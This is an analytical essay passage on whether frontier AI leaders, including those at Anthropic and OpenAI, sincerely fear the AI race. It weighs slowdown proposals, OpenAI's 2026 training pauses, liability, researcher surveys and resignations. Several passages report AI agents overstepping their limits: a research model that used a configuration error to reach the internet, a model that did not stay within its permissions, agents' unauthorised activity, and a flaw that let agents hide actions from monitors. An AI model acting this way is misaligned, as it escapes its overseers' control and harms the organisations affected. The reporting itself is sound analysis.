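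Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, replied "Dario is right" without endorsing any particular policy. Hassabis also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

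Governments were less willing. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Chinese critics called it a Cold War tactic.

A leader who says that competition prevents him from slowing down may be describing his situation accurately, or he may be excusing something he wants to do anyway. One way to tell is to look at what he does when a remedy is available. If he is trapped in a race, he should welcome a rule that binds everyone and let outsiders check that he obeys it, whereas if the race is an excuse, he should prefer vague rules that nobody can enforce. The offer to admit evaluators is mild evidence that the leader is sincere, since it exposes the company to embarrassment. But admitting evaluators would barely slow the company, and the part of the proposal that would slow it more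 still depends on everyone else.

A company in the lead also has a selfish reason to ask for a slowdown, because a limit on progress could preserve its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom but observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked to slow it. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares and had submitted a confidential draft prospectus in June (Anthropic, 2026), three months before the essay. Karpf still allows that the concern may be genuine, and he objects mainly to letting the industry regulate itself.

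Self-interest only partly explains the pattern of replies. The leading companies had the most to gain from keeping their positions fixed, and Anthropic and OpenAI did support a slowdown. Meta, which was behind, did not, but xAI was also behind and Musk supported it. Meta could also afford a slower pace more easily than Anthropic, because it has a large advertising business while Anthropic earns nearly all its revenue from AI. None of the supporters had to give up much to support a slowdown, and they were unlikely to have to once the American government had refused.

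On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would not bend to business or political pressure. It would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. The promise did not mention competitors. This seems hard to reconcile with Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, in which Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own. Both could be true if the company is willing to hold back a particular model it thinks unsafe but not to slow its overall progress. The promise will be tested when Anthropic has a profitable model whose safety is in doubt and a competitor is about to release a similar one.

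### Pauses that competition does not explain

OpenAI slowed its AI development in 2026, although its rivals had not agreed to slow theirs. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August the company paused work on its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. The pause in the training that prepares models for release lasted two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that a coming model called Astra might reach "Critical", a level of hacking ability that the company's safety rules treat as especially dangerous.

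A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, tightened its security and had teams of agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. Late that month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

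| Date in 2026 | Company | Decision | Length or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Dropped its earlier promise to pause | No pause without a significant lead |
| August | OpenAI | Paused some training of its latest models | Two weeks |
| 12 September | Anthropic | Called for slower progress | Evaluators at once, the rest with other companies |
| September | OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models | 11 days |
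| Late September | OpenAI | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Until further notice |
| 19 November | Anthropic | Promised to take as long as safety requires | No condition stated |

In a strict prisoner's dilemma, neither company should stop while the other continues. OpenAI did pause, so either its situation was not a strict prisoner's dilemma or its leaders did not follow the incentives of the race. OpenAI lost little by the shorter pauses. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes a delay about a tenth as long as the four months by which open models trail the paid ones. A company loses more by shelving a finished model, because it gives up the sales while its rivals keep selling theirs.

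OpenAI may also have been freer to absorb the cost because it was not publicly traded. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI had put off its listing until 2027, and that Altman called going public in 2026 "ill-advised". But private ownership does not guarantee caution, since Anthropic was also private when it rewrote its policy in February.

The incidents had probably changed the incentives too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Each might sue, complain to a regulator or stop buying from the company. Anthropic warned its investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry. Moran's *Anthropic makes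 historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026) reports that Anthropic also faces a lawsuit from a coalition of advocacy groups, who allege that it and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

Liability gives these companies a strong incentive to prevent ordinary accidents, such as the one that led OpenAI to pause. The incentive is stronger than a small start-up's because they have more to lose. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price, so it could pay for a break-in many times over. But if a catastrophe killed 150,000 people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the damages would use up the company's entire value, and further deaths would cost its owners nothing. Limited liability therefore still weakens the incentive to prevent the disasters that Amodei warns about most.

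Altman and his colleagues could also have changed their minds about the danger, much as Stockton Rush, who had dismissed written warnings, gave up his first hull after a visible crack appeared. Either a changed belief or a changed incentive would lead a company to pause after a public incident, so a pause over something outsiders were unlikely to discover would be better evidence of its beliefs. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to such a pause because the evidence came from internal tests, but a release might soon have produced another public incident.

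OpenAI also decided for itself when the danger had passed. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every flaw that affected its product safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

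Competition alone also doesn't easily explain why companies behaved differently. Amodei has said that Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022 and held it back, partly because it feared starting a race, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Both companies faced the same market, so the people in charge seem to have made a difference, though not a lasting one. ChatGPT started the race anyway, Anthropic joined it, and by 2026 the company had enormous bills and a policy that made any pause depend on its lead over competitors.

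### What developers and researchers believe

Leaders' statements are a poor guide to what their staff think, and surveys of researchers provide a broader picture. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, but 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Only about 15% of those invited replied, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject. Still, concern about catastrophe is common among researchers who aren't promoting a company.

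Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), asking what they knew about safety research and how worried they were. Most agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that avoiding shutdown and gathering resources would help systems with very different goals achieve them. The least worried experts tended to know least about such ideas, so some may be unworried because they have never met the main arguments. But people who already worry are more likely to read about safety, and a person can know an argument well and still find it weak, as LeCun does.

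Neither result shows whether working for a frontier company changes people's beliefs the way being assigned a side changed the debaters' beliefs. Comparing company staff with university researchers would help, but people who think AI is too dangerous to build may never apply for the jobs. A researcher would need to ask the same people about their beliefs before they joined and a year later.

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) studied how developers rank risks in their daily work. They interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM, which makes AI agents for businesses but does not compete at the frontier. Each developer ranked five risks they had rated as relevant to their product and explained the order.

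The developers paid most attention to risks that could make the product fail, such as wrong answers, attacks on the agent's tools and unhappy clients. They gave lower priority to wider harms, such as lost jobs. One developer put off dealing with the risk that the agent would exploit users' trust, because it was "much longer along the road map". Legal requirements, which 11 of the 35 developers mentioned, raised the priority of some risks.

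Many knew of safeguards but found them burdensome. Twenty-two mentioned the extra engineering work, 12 said safeguards made the agent perform worse, and nine said they lacked time. An agent that must ask a person before every important step is safer, but it does less of the work customers bought it to do. Fifteen described risks that were partly another team's responsibility. One of them, who called himself "the tech guy", said that if the system could not be made reproducible, that was the organisation's responsibility.

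Developers can neglect a risk without being optimistic about the danger. Their schedules and duties determined which risks they worked on, much as reviews at Thiokol and NASA determined which warnings reached senior managers. Awareness also mattered. Nine developers said that agents were too new for the company to have established guidance, and some had to rely on their own judgement. Contrary to the general pattern, a few developers gave a risk higher priority because nobody yet knew how to fix it.

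Everyone in the study had already worked on reducing risks, so the average developer may pay less attention to risks than the participants did. The figures count how many people raised a point in conversation, so someone who didn't mention deadlines may still have been short of time. A low rank for job losses is hard to call neglect, because an engineer working on a customer-support tool can do little about unemployment.

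### Employees who gave up shares

Few people at these companies have taken anything like an own-stake test, but some who resigned have. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that he put at about 85% of his family's net worth. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone. The broadcaster NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested and about two months before the company went public.

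Their choices are good evidence that they were sincere, since neither man could gain as much from publicity as he stood to lose, but weaker evidence of how large a risk they perceived. Someone who expects disaster within a few years has less use for money in ten years, so giving it up is a smaller sacrifice for him than for a colleague who expects a normal retirement. Employees may also leave because they disagree with a manager or dislike the work, and later say they left on principle.

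Those who stayed may also have seen danger. Some presumably agree with Coxon about the risk and think they can reduce it from inside, which is Amodei's argument applied to a single job. Others may want the money. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of the share offering, but whether they sold is weak evidence of how they saw the risk. A person with most of his wealth in one company has good reason to sell some shares whatever he thinks of AI, and even someone who expects a catastrophe may hold his shares because he expects the price to rise until it happens.

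Each time a worried researcher resigns, the average level of concern inside the company also falls slightly, even though nobody has changed their mind.

### Who stays at the frontier

The same process may operate on whole companies. Frontier models cost so much to train that only firms able to raise tens of billions of dollars can keep up. People who think the technology is too dangerous don't found such firms, and founders who become too alarmed to continue drop out. The leaders who remain either saw less danger or had an argument for building AI despite it. On this view, selection partly explains why frontier developers accept so much risk, just as it helps explain why the Canadian inventors who ignored advice to stop were so optimistic.

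Investors add to this selection. Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81.3 billion from the public and a further $26 billion from companies including Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, which gain when AI developers buy more computing power. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. A company that told investors it might stop for three years would have found it harder to raise that money.

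Amodei thinks selection can favour caution instead. He wanted to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed, so that others would compete on safety in what he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic's revenue rose from $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $33.2 billion in the same period of 2026, so a company can warn of catastrophe and prosper. But customers pay for safety they can notice, such as an agent that doesn't delete their files. They have much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would hit everyone, whichever company they bought from. Anthropic could therefore profit from reliable products and still lose out if it paused for long. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI largely takes over improving AI. That is one of the two developments that made Amodei call for a slowdown.

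Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep-learning research team, thinks incentives lead some companies to exaggerate risk instead. In 2023 he told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were creating fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI, which anyone can download and change. Strict rules would burden a small open-source project more than a company with hundreds of lawyers. Fear may also help to sell the product, since a model that could threaten civilisation sounds like one that could transform a business. According to the story on Boston 25 News, the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, and Quartz described Amodei's January essay as partly a "positioning statement".

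If Ng is right, leaders' warnings overstate what they believe, and their decision to build AI is much less puzzling. His argument explains why companies might favour licences and other rules that are hard for newcomers to meet, but not why university researchers with nothing to sell report similar fears, or why Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth. Ng also has a financial interest, because he invests in AI start-ups that strict rules could harm.

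The prospectus is an imperfect test of whether Anthropic talks about extinction to attract investors. Companies that sell shares have a legal reason to disclose anything that could go wrong, since investors can sue over what they leave out, so the 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus are weak evidence that the company is afraid. What the prospectus emphasizes is more informative. If Anthropic believed that talk of extinction attracted investors, it should have stressed the subject when it was asking them for a record sum. Mowshowitz found that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated the problem of controlling AI as fairly ordinary. In his view, the company was playing the danger down.
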